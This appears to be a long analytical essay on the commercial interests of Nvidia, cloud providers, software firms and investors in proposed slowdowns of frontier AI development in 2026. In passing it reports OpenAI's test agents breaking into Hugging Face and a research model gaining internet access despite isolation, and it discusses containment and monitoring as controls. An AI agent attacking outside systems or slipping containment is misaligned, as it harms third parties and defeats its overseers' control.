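A model company that puts less of its computing power into training also needs fewer new chips, at least for a while. A real slowdown would therefore affect its suppliers even if its customers noticed nothing. The suppliers' accounts make it fairly easy to predict who should object and to what. It is better to make those predictions before looking at what the firms' leaders said, because a critic can make almost any statement look self-interested afterwards.

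### What Nvidia has to lose

Nvidia earned 93 per cent of its revenue from data centres in the quarter to 25 October 2026, $107.6 billion out of $115.8 billion, according to the company. About 56 per cent of the data-centre revenue came from the giant cloud and internet companies. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, and had grown 195 per cent over the year, according to secwatch.observer. Growth rates over the year imply that the giant companies' share was about 69 per cent a year earlier.

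Nvidia therefore seems to depend less on a few buyers than it used to. But specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave rent machines to some of the same companies, including OpenAI, that rent from the largest cloud companies. If the leading model companies all trained less, both the specialist and the largest clouds would order fewer chips.

Nvidia also invests in its customers. In late 2025 it announced plans to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI and up to $10 billion into Anthropic. It is a major backer of the French model company Mistral, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026). *젠슨 황 엔비디아 CEO "사이버보안, AI 다음 대형 시장"* (권, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion.

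Critics call these deals circular, because money Nvidia puts into an AI company can come back as chip orders. Jensen Huang answered them at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September: "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in" (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). He was joking, but if the real ratio is anything like that, Nvidia has far more at stake in selling chips than in its shares of AI companies. A slowdown that made Anthropic more profitable but cut its chip orders would then hurt Nvidia on balance.

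If sales fell, Nvidia could not easily cut its own spending to match, and would be left paying for parts it did not need. Its gross margin of 74.8 per cent means that it spent about $29 billion on making what it sold in the quarter. At that rate, its $390 billion of supply commitments would last more than three years, though rising sales would use them up faster. Huang has also described telling suppliers' chief executives how big the industry will become, so that they invest too. At the Goldman conference, he forecast that global spending on AI infrastructure could reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by 2030.

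Based on these figures, Nvidia should dislike anything that slows the growth of computing capacity, such as a halt to training, local opposition to data centres or a ban on exports. It should care much less about a delay between finishing a model and selling it, and should welcome safety rules that make its customers buy more chips.

### Training models and running them

Customers use Nvidia's processors both to train models and to run the finished ones, which is called inference. According to a transcript from Singju Post (2025), an interviewer told Huang in September 2025 that inference already made up over 40 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. That figure is more than a year old, and training and inference have since become harder to separate. For example, when Claude writes code for Anthropic's researchers, the chips are running a finished model to help build the next one.

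Many chips can both train and run AI models, so a halt to training affects chip orders indirectly. Suppose Nvidia's customers own 100 units of computing power, using 40 for training and 60 for running models. Next year they want 50 per cent more of each, so they buy 50 units.

If they hold training at 40 instead, they buy only 30. Nvidia's sales fall by 40 per cent even though its customers use 30 per cent more computing power than before. If they stop training altogether, they can move the 40 idle units to running models. They then need 90 units and already own 100, so they buy nothing. A year later, if demand for running models again grows by half, they need 135 units and buy 35, less than half of the 75 they would have bought without the halt.

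Economists call this the accelerator effect. Equipment sales depend on how fast use of the equipment is growing, so even a mild slowdown in that growth can cause a steep fall in orders. The example leaves out the replacement of old chips and assumes that customers already have enough machines. Many did not in late 2026, so a short halt to training would mostly have shortened the queue for new ones.

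| Measure | Chips for training | Chips for running models |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay to releases | Little change | Slightly slower growth while customers wait for better models |
| 60 to 90 days before researchers may use a new model | Slightly slower growth, because research takes longer | Little change while researchers use the old model |
| Cap on the size of training runs | Orders for the largest systems fall | Spare machines meet some of the demand |
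| Halt to frontier training | Orders stop | Idle training machines replace new purchases for a time |
| Compulsory testing and monitoring | Little change | Orders rise |

The measures Amodei and Altman have proposed are mostly those that would hurt Nvidia least. Amodei also thinks businesses have obtained at most a tenth of the value of existing models. If he is right, demand for running models could keep Nvidia busy for years, and Huang might have little reason to worry about pacing.

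September's calls for a slowdown have not visibly reduced orders either. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) gives Nvidia's sales forecast for the following quarter as $130 billion. That quarter has an extra week, so weekly sales would grow by about 4 per cent, after total sales grew by 20 per cent in the quarter before. Companies often forecast cautiously, so the lower growth is not good evidence that Amodei's essay had an effect. Nvidia also reported that it had expanded Anthropic's access to its chips through cloud providers and that its newest machines would soon be running at Musk's company, so Amodei and Musk were both still adding capacity after asking for a slower pace.

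### Huang's statements from July to October

Huang rejected the warnings well before anyone called for pacing. In July he told Axios (2026) that talk of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and that Washington should not let science fiction influence policy. He thought scaring workers and companies away from using AI was more dangerous.

Huang made his remark about cyber warnings on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, so he was not replying to it. The phrase "sales pitch" comes from Hsiao's summary. Bomey quotes him as saying that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry had new products on the way, and asking what better way there was "to create demand than to create a problem".

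Bomey took this as an accusation that the security business benefits from fear. 권 read it more mildly, as an observation that AI creates new threats and so new demand for defences. Huang had just said cybersecurity was probably AI's next big use, and added that there were responsible and less desirable ways to go about it. But he also asked who wouldn't want a market "hysterical about their product", which fits Bomey's reading better. Either way, Nvidia stands to gain from the same fear, because it works with security companies such as CrowdStrike and defenders would need computing power around the clock.

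Reports disagree about when Huang advised companies to pace themselves. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, dates the advice to August in the headline and to "weeks earlier" in the article. But the article also connects the advice with a phone call Huang took from President Trump on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reported both the call and the advice that day. Huang said companies should pause or pace their work "if they feel that their company is ..."

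On the phone, Trump called the fears a hoax. Huang agreed in general terms, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), though Dina notes that he did not use the word "hoax". Huang also praised Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, for having "great courage", and said organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent that day.

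The next day, 15 September, Huang followed Amodei onto the stage at Dreamforce. According to *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," and his advice on speed was to "run as fast as you can".

By 18 September Huang was telling CBS News, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"* (2026), that companies should press on despite the warnings. He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at 0 per cent. Dina treats this as a hardening of his position. Huang also said that a product should never ship before it is ready, and Dina points out that this is different from going as fast as possible.

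The correct date makes a change of mind less likely. Only one day separates the advice to pace from "run as fast as you can", and only four days separate it from the zero. No new evidence about AI safety in those few days would explain the change. He probably believed throughout that a company that has lost control should stop, and that no company has lost control. In October he told Nolan that the technology was "completely in our control".

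Huang's answer of zero is also narrow, because it covers only one outcome by one date. Someone could be certain that the world will survive until 2031 and still expect AI agents to do a great deal of damage. Taken literally, a probability of zero could never be revised, whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Huang presumably meant that the chance was too small to bother with. Most listeners would have expected that answer from someone who sells AI chips.

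### Huang's argument

Huang made his case most fully in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, published on 23 September. Dina (2026) summarises the interview in *'Don't ship the product'*.

He denies that anyone must choose between speed and safety. He sees safety as a matter of engineering, and thinks the attack on Hugging Face revealed two engineering problems. One is containment, which means isolating AI agents during tests so that they cannot reach anything else. The other is alignment, which he describes as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. He gave Nolan a comparison from the early internet, when clicking on a website could infect a computer with a virus. Browsers solved this by running each website in isolation.

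Huang also argues that a company decides for itself when to release a product. If a product isn't ready, he told Klein, "Don't ship the product". Klein brought up the employees' July letter, which describes intense pressure on every company not to slow down alone, but Huang rejected this. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) quotes him as saying, "These are companies with agency." He said he could not believe that the American public was pushing them to launch untested products.

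His last point is that the law already punishes a company that gets this wrong, through civil and possibly criminal liability. He had added at Dreamforce that market forces discipline companies too, 鲍 reports for Wallstreetcn. He therefore wants governments to apply the laws they have. He told Klein that it was new to him for company heads to want exemptions from antitrust or product liability rules in order to slow down. The complaint about product liability does not fit Amodei, who has said he wants regulation in addition to it.

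Huang told Klein that he supported third-party safety auditors, one of the things the employees' letter asked for.

### An attack that happened before release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had not shipped the agents, so a rule against shipping unready products would not have prevented the attack.

Huang's answer is containment. He told Klein that if companies say they have no means of containing their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". That is much more drastic than anything Amodei or Altman has proposed, but Huang risks nothing by saying it because he does not think any company lacks those means.

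The condition is also hard to apply. No company is likely to announce that it cannot contain its experiments. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems in August, but a research model still got limited internet access in September. Huang told Nolan that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented all the incidents so far. He may well be right, but people can say that of most accidents, and it doesn't help anyone decide in advance whether a company's containment is good enough. In the same interview, he said he was "willing to accept no incidents of cybersecurity". A regulator applying that standard would have had grounds to stop OpenAI twice by October. It is stricter than the standard of Altman, who had said the world might have to accept some bad things, including major hacks, in return for AI's benefits.

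Huang's September advice leaves the decision with the company, which should slow down if it *feels* out of control. The auditors he supports could correct a company's wrong impression of itself, but they would need legal powers to stop a dangerous experiment. American law does not yet give them those powers, and Huang said at Dreamforce that no new laws were necessary.

Existing law works best after somebody has suffered a measurable loss and wants to sue. American computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break into systems on purpose, so it is poorly suited to cases where software does so against its maker's wishes. A victim can still bring a civil claim, but might have business reasons not to. Once Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is complete, Nvidia may not want it to sue OpenAI, one of the largest users of Nvidia's chips.

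The argument is weakest for a model that a company never intends to sell. Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2 but used it heavily in its own work. If such a model sped up research faster than anyone could check the results, the company would have no product to hold back and no customers to complain. Amodei's proposed wait before internal use is a response to that danger, which Huang's advice about shipping does not address.

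Huang also told Nolan that people who believe AI will end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it." Coxon did stop. The demand is reasonable to make of one researcher, but it is less convincing for a whole company that expects a less careful rival to carry on.

Huang told Klein that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI destroying society at 10 per cent, was being irresponsible, and that the number was not grounded in science. He cited Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which turned out to be wrong. That mistake is a fair reason to trust Hinton's forecasts less, but it does not justify an estimate of zero. Huang's own estimate of zero is no better grounded in measurement than Hinton's 10 per cent.

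Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang is "talking his own book", meaning that his opinions favour his investments, but is also a genuine techno-optimist. This seems right, though Huang's sincerity is harder to confirm than Amodei's. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence before he had a company to protect. Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993, so there is no record of his views on AI from a time when he had no chips to sell.

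### Safety work that needs more chips

Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verifying its designs and 20 per cent into creating them. He said most AI labs put 80 per cent into capability. He expects their balance to reverse, and thinks the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold.

If those shares apply to computing power, a lab that now uses 80 units for capability and 20 for evaluation would raise evaluation to 200 units. For 200 to be 80 per cent of the total, the total must be 250, which leaves 50 for capability. The lab would do three-eighths less capability work, which most people would call a considerable slowdown, but it would need two and a half times as much computing power as it does now.

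Huang calls safety an engineering problem, and Nvidia also sells a product to address it. TechPowerUp lists a new "Open Agent Safety Platform" among the quarter's products. The platform combines free software for isolating agents with Nvidia processors that monitor the agents and enforce security rules in hardware.

By the standard Huang applied to the cyber warnings, that would make his own argument a sales pitch. It is fairer to judge the warnings and his argument by their content. Isolating agents is good practice whoever profits from it, and OpenAI chose much the same remedy after its own failures. But Huang's business interests help predict which parts of the safety agenda he would support. He backs auditors, evaluation and containment, all of which use chips, and opposes a slower pace and new laws, which might reduce orders. Dina reports that he also complains that alarmism is hurting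 the industry, which fits the pattern.

His enthusiasm for open-weight models also fits Nvidia's business interests. On a tour of Europe in October, he urged the continent to compete in AI and recommended open models as its best way to catch up. Nolan points out that these models lower costs for the companies that build on them, but the hardware money still goes to Nvidia. Mistral, for example, trained its Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia processors. Each additional country or company that runs its own model is a customer that does not have to go through Amazon or Microsoft and might not be affected at all by a slowdown among the leading American labs.

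Revenue explains his praise for Coxon less well, because a chip seller had no commercial reason to call Coxon courageous for saying that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives.

### Selling chips to China

Amodei supports tighter controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which is a second source of conflict with Nvidia. Pacing would reduce Nvidia's sales to its existing customers, while export controls restrict which customers it can sell to.

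The controls currently seem to cost Nvidia little revenue that investors are counting on, since its forecast for the quarter after October assumes none from data-centre processors in China. Tighter rules would reduce its chances of future sales there, which could be worth a lot. China, including Hong Kong, provided about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. If Chinese buyers added a tenth to the present level of data-centre sales, Nvidia would take in nearly $11 billion more each quarter.

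How much Nvidia loses by not selling to China depends on demand elsewhere. As long as American customers want every chip Nvidia can make, it can sell them the chips it cannot sell in China, and it loses very little. If a slowdown left American customers with enough chips, China would become the obvious place to sell the surplus. Amodei's two policies together would therefore cost Nvidia more than the sum of their separate costs.

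In his plan, though, they belong together, because the controls help keep China behind while democratic countries slow down. Selling China the surplus would shorten the time available for safety work.

Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips. Evidence could, in principle, settle his disagreement with Amodei. Imported chips would improve Chinese AI over the next few years, but a ban makes Chinese companies and officials spend more on a domestic industry, which might matter more in the long run. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly China could build competitive chips with and without the ban. Huang has an obvious interest in lifting the controls, and Amodei has an interest in keeping them because Chinese developers publish cheap models that compete with his.

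### Nvidia's rivals and suppliers

The same method gives predictions for other chip firms. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI processors, made a deal with OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. A training halt would delay those installations. But AMD is trying to catch up with Nvidia, which releases new hardware almost every year, so a slower market might suit AMD better than it would suit Nvidia.

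Unlike Nvidia, memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could turn to the phone and computer manufacturers they already supply, who would take some of the memory that data centres no longer wanted, probably at a lower price.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, makes them for Nvidia, AMD and Apple, so it has a much larger stake in how many chips the world buys than in which of those companies wins. ASML, in the Netherlands, sells TSMC the machines that print the circuits, so the accelerator effect applies to it twice. If chip sales merely stopped growing, TSMC would need hardly any new factories, and ASML's orders could collapse while the chip makers were still doing well. Export controls already bar ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, so Amodei's two policies affect it too.

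Smaller suppliers have made commitments too. TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia has plans with Amkor, Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and several others to expand production of parts and packaging. A factory takes years to pay for itself, and leaving it idle for six months would cost its owner money.

Chip makers and cloud companies would all lose sales if frontier training stopped for long, so a public call for a halt from one of their chief executives would be strong evidence of real concern.

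### Cloud companies are paid over many years

Nvidia earns money when a customer buys a machine, while cloud companies earn it over the years that a customer rents one. Cloud companies are therefore better protected from a slowdown. Anthropic, for example, would have to keep paying for the computing power it has committed to buy, even during a training halt. Its cloud providers would lose that revenue only when the contracts ended or if Anthropic could not pay.

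A slower pace could even ease cloud companies' finances. If Amazon had cut its capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 by a third, it would have saved about $25 billion, more than half of its $42.4 billion cash outflow over the past year. But AWS would have had fewer machines to rent out later.

No cloud company wants to make that cut alone, because its customers would go to a competitor with spare machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in much the same position as the two model companies in the earlier example, which race although both would earn more by slowing down. The cloud companies could not lawfully agree among themselves to build less, but a law that slowed their customers down would have the same effect.

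**Microsoft** earns money from Azure whichever model company wins. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and a month later it announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic. It also builds its own MAI models. A halt to training would hurt Azure, but a limit that applied only at the frontier might give the MAI models time to catch up, and Copilot could do well with existing models. In September, Satya Nadella endorsed a slower pace but did not say what Microsoft would do about it, so his endorsement does not show which of these interests he would put first.

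**Google** has the most complicated position because it is Anthropic's competitor, supplier and part-owner. It designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on Nvidia than its competitors do. A slowdown might protect its search business from AI, a benefit no chip maker would get, but it would hurt Google's fast-growing cloud business. Demis Hassabis, who agreed with the call for pacing, runs Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini. His agreement is evidence of the laboratory's position, but a colleague responsible for cloud sales might have answered differently.

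**Amazon**'s Nova models are further from the frontier, so a cap on the largest training runs would hurt it less than a fall in cloud rentals. Andy Jassy spoke to investors in October about how quickly customers take up new capacity. He has also forecast that six to eight comparable frontier models will coexist, which would suit Amazon because it resells other firms' models. If a safety law had such high fixed costs that only three companies could comply, Amazon would have fewer models to resell and those three companies would have more bargaining power over it. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, but their interests differ on this point.

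**Oracle and CoreWeave** have no frontier models of their own that might catch up during a slowdown. Oracle has a large software business to fall back on, but OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing power from it over roughly five years. That contract protects Oracle only while OpenAI can pay. If a slowdown lowered OpenAI's revenue or made investors less willing to fund it, Oracle would be left with data centres built for one very large customer.

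CoreWeave does little besides renting out AI machines, and Microsoft alone provided 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024. It can be expected to oppose a long training halt more strongly than any of the larger cloud companies. However, an unusual agreement from September 2025 gives it some protection by requiring Nvidia, until 2032, to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot rent to anyone else. If model companies stopped training and left those machines idle, Nvidia would lose sales of new chips and also pay rent on some of the old ones.

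## Companies that build products on AI models

Application firms buy from model companies, whereas Nvidia and the cloud companies sell to them. Application firms have reason both to want their suppliers' models to improve and to fear that improvement.

When Anthropic releases a better Claude model, Cursor can offer its customers a better code editor almost at once, without doing any of the research. But the same release improves Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to the same programmers. A good enough model might even let people ask for a finished program without using an editor.

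The suppliers are also much stronger than most of their customers. According to a headline in The Information, a technology news site, Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 89 per cent of AI start-up revenue.

An AI supplier can quickly become a competitor, as happened to the design software company Figma. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, Anthropic asked Figma and its competitor Canva to act as partners weeks before launching its own tool, Claude Design. Just before the launch, Anthropic added features that made the tool compete directly with theirs. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's chief product officer left Figma's board.

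In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and quietly reduced its performance for customers who were using it to build AI software or hardware. After complaints, it agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. Anthropic said it wanted to stop rival labs and foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own technology. Some developers suspected that it wanted to keep the best technology for its own products. Anthropic may have had both reasons.

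### A coding start-up waiting for the next model

Suppose a start-up sells an AI agent that repairs faulty software, and a typical repair takes 20 steps that must all succeed. If the underlying model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, the agent completes about 36 per cent of repairs (0.95²⁰). At 98 per cent, it completes about 67 per cent. Customers may have no use for the agent at the lower accuracy but gladly pay for it at the higher one, so the start-up has good reason to promise the product before any model can run it properly.

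A delay could then ruin the start-up. If it has $100 million and spends $10 million a month, a model that arrives in three months leaves it $70 million to win customers. A six-month delay would leave it $10 million, enough for one more month.

But the new model might also bring a cheaper competitor. Say each repair costs the model company 40 cents of computing power, for which it charges the start-up $1. The start-up has 20 cents of other costs, so it has to charge at least $1.20, while the model company could do the same repair for 60 cents.

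Whether the start-up should want the model on time therefore depends on how likely its supplier is to compete. Suppose the start-up would be worth $500 million if the model arrived on time and the supplier stayed out of its market, but $100 million if the supplier entered. If the model came late, the start-up would be worth $300 million either way, since the supplier would have nothing new to sell. With *p* as the probability that the supplier enters, the start-up prefers the model on time when

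500(1 − *p*) + 100*p* > 300, or *p* < 0.5.

Two founders with identical products could therefore disagree about a slowdown simply because one trusts Anthropic more.

Slower releases would also save the start-up some work. A team that gets a new model every nine weeks and spends three weeks adapting its product to each one loses a third of its time. The start-up could also bargain for a lower price as cheaper open-weight models caught up.

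### A software firm that charges for each user

An established software firm has more customers to lose and usually more money to support itself while it waits. Suppose a customer pays $1,200 a year for each of 10,000 employees who use the software, or $12 million in total. If AI agents let the customer do the same work with 6,000 employees, it will pay only $7.2 million.

The software firm can try to recover the difference by selling agents itself. Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 for each conversation an agent handled. At that price, the firm would need 2.4 million conversations a year to replace the missing $4.8 million. It would also have to pay for the computing power behind every conversation, so it would keep a smaller share of this revenue than of the revenue it lost.

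A slowdown would give such a firm time to make the change. If its contracts last three years, about a third come up for renewal each year, so in two years it could offer agents to about two-thirds of its customers before much better models arrived. It already holds its customers' records and knows which employees may see which records, and a newcomer would have to reproduce both. The firm's agents would also improve more slowly, but it depends less on the next model than the coding start-up does. Software shares rose after the September calls, and investors may have reasoned this way.

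People in the industry use "SaaSpocalypse", from "software as a service", to describe the fear that AI will wipe out such firms. Moore (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the SaaSpocalypse is 'crazy nonsense'*, reports that Benioff rejected the idea and Jensen Huang agreed with him. Kelly (2026), in *‘It’s going to make software so much better’*, adds that software providers still face big changes. Benioff was speaking at his own company's conference, to customers who would soon decide whether to renew, so he would probably have said the same whatever he believed. If he is right, however, Salesforce has less to gain from a slowdown than the example suggests.

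### Who gets the new model first

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days should suit application firms, because Anthropic could sell them a new model before using it in its own research. But the wait would not necessarily stop Anthropic's product teams from using the model to improve Claude Code.

Holding back a release is much worse for application firms, because the model company has the new model and its customers don't. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily while the company had no plans to release it. In April 2026, according to The Decoder, Andreessen Horowitz partner Martin Casado predicted that only the model companies would eventually have the most powerful models, and that everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions, which are trained to imitate them. Casado also has an interest in the matter, since he invested in Cursor and sits on its board.

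An AI company can also release a model to a few customers first. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to "a limited set of organizations", according to The AI Downside's *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (2026). There can be good safety reasons for this, especially if a model is good at hacking. But if OpenAI gives early access to one coding company and not its competitor, that choice could decide which of them wins a contract.

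### The start-ups that pacing worried

The September pledges worried some application firms, as Hornstein reported that month in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, a newsletter for The Information. The headline refers only to "some" start-ups, so it can't be used to estimate how many were worried. Hornstein thought it unclear how the pledges would affect Anthropic's and OpenAI's share offerings, but noted that they had already made more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington alert to AI's risks.

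A start-up founder who has promised customers a feature that needs the next model may fear that the model will come late, and one who competes with Claude Code may fear that Anthropic will have it first. Both fears are likely given the start-ups' economic interests, but they are inferences and don't come from Hornstein's account.

In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports a related argument from critics outside the start-ups, that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the leading labs just as many others are trying to catch up. Application firms would then have fewer suppliers to choose from. Limits on only the leading labs would instead give application firms more choice as other labs caught up.

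### Benioff's comparison with carmakers

These accounts include only a handful of leaders of companies that build products on AI models, and several were discussing their suppliers' conduct rather than the pace of AI development. Their remarks cannot represent a sector of thousands of companies.

Benioff interviewed Amodei, Altman and Huang at Dreamforce and avoided siding clearly with any of them. Stanciuc reports that Benioff thinks the labs can set their own pace and must be held accountable. In an interview for *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026), he dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, but said society has to hold companies responsible for their technology "before people are hurt". He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI and instead suggested product liability, comparing AI companies to carmakers, which are liable when a vehicle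 malfunctions.

This position is convenient for Salesforce, which buys models from some AI companies and invests in others. Its chief executive has to work with all of them, so he has good reason not to take sides. Product liability would also leave Salesforce's suppliers free to keep improving the models it needs.

But by the logic of his comparison, Salesforce might be sued if a fault in an OpenAI model made a Salesforce agent harm somebody. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick responsible when a wheel from another manufacturer collapsed, because Buick should have inspected it. The risk to Salesforce is limited because American product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, while faulty sales software usually causes only financial losses. Business customers generally have to recover such losses under their contracts, which can limit the amount.

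Benioff also told Herrera that only the companies "know what's going on in their lab", and concluded that they must hold themselves responsible for safety. Outsiders' lack of knowledge is at least as good an argument for embedded evaluators, because a victim who cannot find out what happened inside a lab will struggle to prove a case in court.

LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) describes Benioff, Altman and Huang as unanimous in rejecting a slowdown and preferring self-regulation to legal limits. This is fair to Huang but not to Altman. According to Herrera, Altman said at the conference that companies should pace development so that safety stays ahead of capabilities.

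### Hugging Face and open evaluation

Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which is more a marketplace for application firms than an application firm itself. It hosts more than 3 million models. More than 200,000 companies use it to find, evaluate, adapt and run models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

Delangue has criticised the American labs more for secrecy than for speed. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Delangue accused them in August of building in silos, and that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from his platform. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used a Chinese model to investigate. An open-weight model has an advantage for such work because a victim can run it on its own machines without sending details of the attack to an outside company.

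A slowdown that applied only to the leading closed labs would probably help Hugging Face, since the open models it hosts would have time to catch up, but the company could be badly hurt by a law that let governments block the release of open-weight models. So Delangue has a business reason to care more about which models a law covers than about how fast the most advanced models improve.

Hugging Face also benefits from open evaluation, in which testers publish their methods and results for anyone to check. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026), published on 22 September, describes work on this with Britain's AI Security Institute. Reproducibility matters because small differences in method can change a score greatly. A model with an even chance of solving each problem will score about 50 per cent if it gets one attempt at each, but about 87.5 per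 cent if it gets three independent attempts and only one has to succeed. A buyer who sees only the two scores might think they belong to different models.

Open evaluation helps safety because outsiders can repeat a test instead of trusting the company that ran it. It also helps Hugging Face's business, since it can show that a little-known open model competes with Claude or GPT, which gives developers a reason to visit the platform. If the most important evaluations happened only inside Anthropic and OpenAI, Hugging Face would have a much smaller part in them.

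However, open tests cannot replace embedded evaluators. Outsiders can't run open tests on a model they have no access to, and nobody should publish a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which a public benchmark would not have covered.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face further complicates Delangue's position. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. Nvidia is probably paying mainly for influence over the platform where developers find models. The Information's *Nvidia Agrees to Buy Open Source AI Platform Hugging Face* calls the platform a strategic asset. Huang has promised to keep it open to every model builder and not to require Nvidia's chips. Developers would notice if he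 broke that promise outright, but perhaps not if the platform's rankings gradually came to favour models that help sell Nvidia's chips.

### Wu, Field and Slack

Scott Wu's company, Cognition, resembles the coding start-up in the example. It makes Devin, an AI programming agent, and The Information headlined an article on its finances "Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn". A company that spends cash quickly has less time to wait for a better model. Wu also has reason to worry about suppliers. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply cut the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude, and Cognition bought Windsurf the following month. Cognition has since trained its own coding models, starting from an open-weight base model.

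If Wu asked for faster releases, the needs of his company, Cognition, would be enough to explain it. Asking for a long delay would be better evidence of what he believes, unless Cognition's own models had become good enough for the company to benefit from the delay.

Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, is one of Anthropic's sharper critics. After Anthropic released Claude Design, he said that the company was "not consistently candid in their communications", echoing the words OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Altman in 2023. Field has a grievance because Anthropic went from being Figma's partner to its competitor, but he also saw the dealings himself. His remark is evidence about how Anthropic treats partners, but it offers little evidence about whether Amodei is sincere about slowing down.

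Quinn Slack, who runs the coding start-up Amp and has long been an Anthropic customer, said that if the model race has a single winner, that company can "push around and stomp their customers". This worry is consistent with either supporting or opposing a slowdown. Amp would be left with one supplier if one company won the race, or if a slowdown let one company keep a large lead. Slack should prefer whichever pace leaves several good models on the market.

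### Customers who had already switched

Supplier changes after September would not by themselves show that the pledges had badly frightened application firms, because customers were already cutting costs and switching before then. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that some clients of Highspring, a consulting firm, were pulling back until they could prove that their AI spending paid off. Uber said it had used up its annual AI budget in four months, and it introduced spending tiers for some AI tools.

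By late July, founders, software executives and researchers were moving budgets to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They did so partly because of cost and partly because they distrusted Anthropic. Besides Claude Design and the hidden limits on Fable 5, customers had to accept that Anthropic would now keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days.

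Customers were renegotiating contracts in the autumn too, but mainly over money. Parekh cites managers at three software firms who said that Anthropic ends a customer's discount once the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract. The customer must then negotiate a new agreement or pay more. OpenAI was cutting prices to catch up. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* also describes big customers renegotiating their annual contracts. Customers who refuse to commit to more spending may fear a slowdown, but they may equally expect prices to fall.

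Usage data could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose application firms had been moving two percentage points of their usage to open-weight models each month before 12 September. If they moved five points a month afterwards, and prices had not changed, the pledges would be a plausible cause. If they still moved two, the pledges probably made little difference. The same test will take longer for Amodei's November proposals, because they were only days old in early December and few annual contracts had come up for renewal since.

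## Investors and share prices

Investors own parts of every kind of company in this dispute, from chip makers to coding start-ups. A few have spoken publicly about AI rules, and many more have bought or sold shares on days when a slowdown was in the news. Share prices are in one way better evidence than speeches, because investors who misjudge them lose money. But shareholders bet on profits, and someone who correctly expected AI to end civilisation could not profit from being right. Share prices can help show who would lose money in a slowdown, but they are of little use for judging whether one is necessary.

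### Andreessen Horowitz's mixed portfolio

In a July 2024 podcast, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, welcomed Donald Trump's promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes the podcast at length. Horowitz thought governments should regulate AI once "things start happening that do need regulation". He compared acting earlier to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that nobody could control.

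Horowitz spoke two years before Amodei's essay, so he was not answering it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could well count as something happening by his test. Since he spoke, his firm has helped fund Leading the Future, the political group that wants light national rules.

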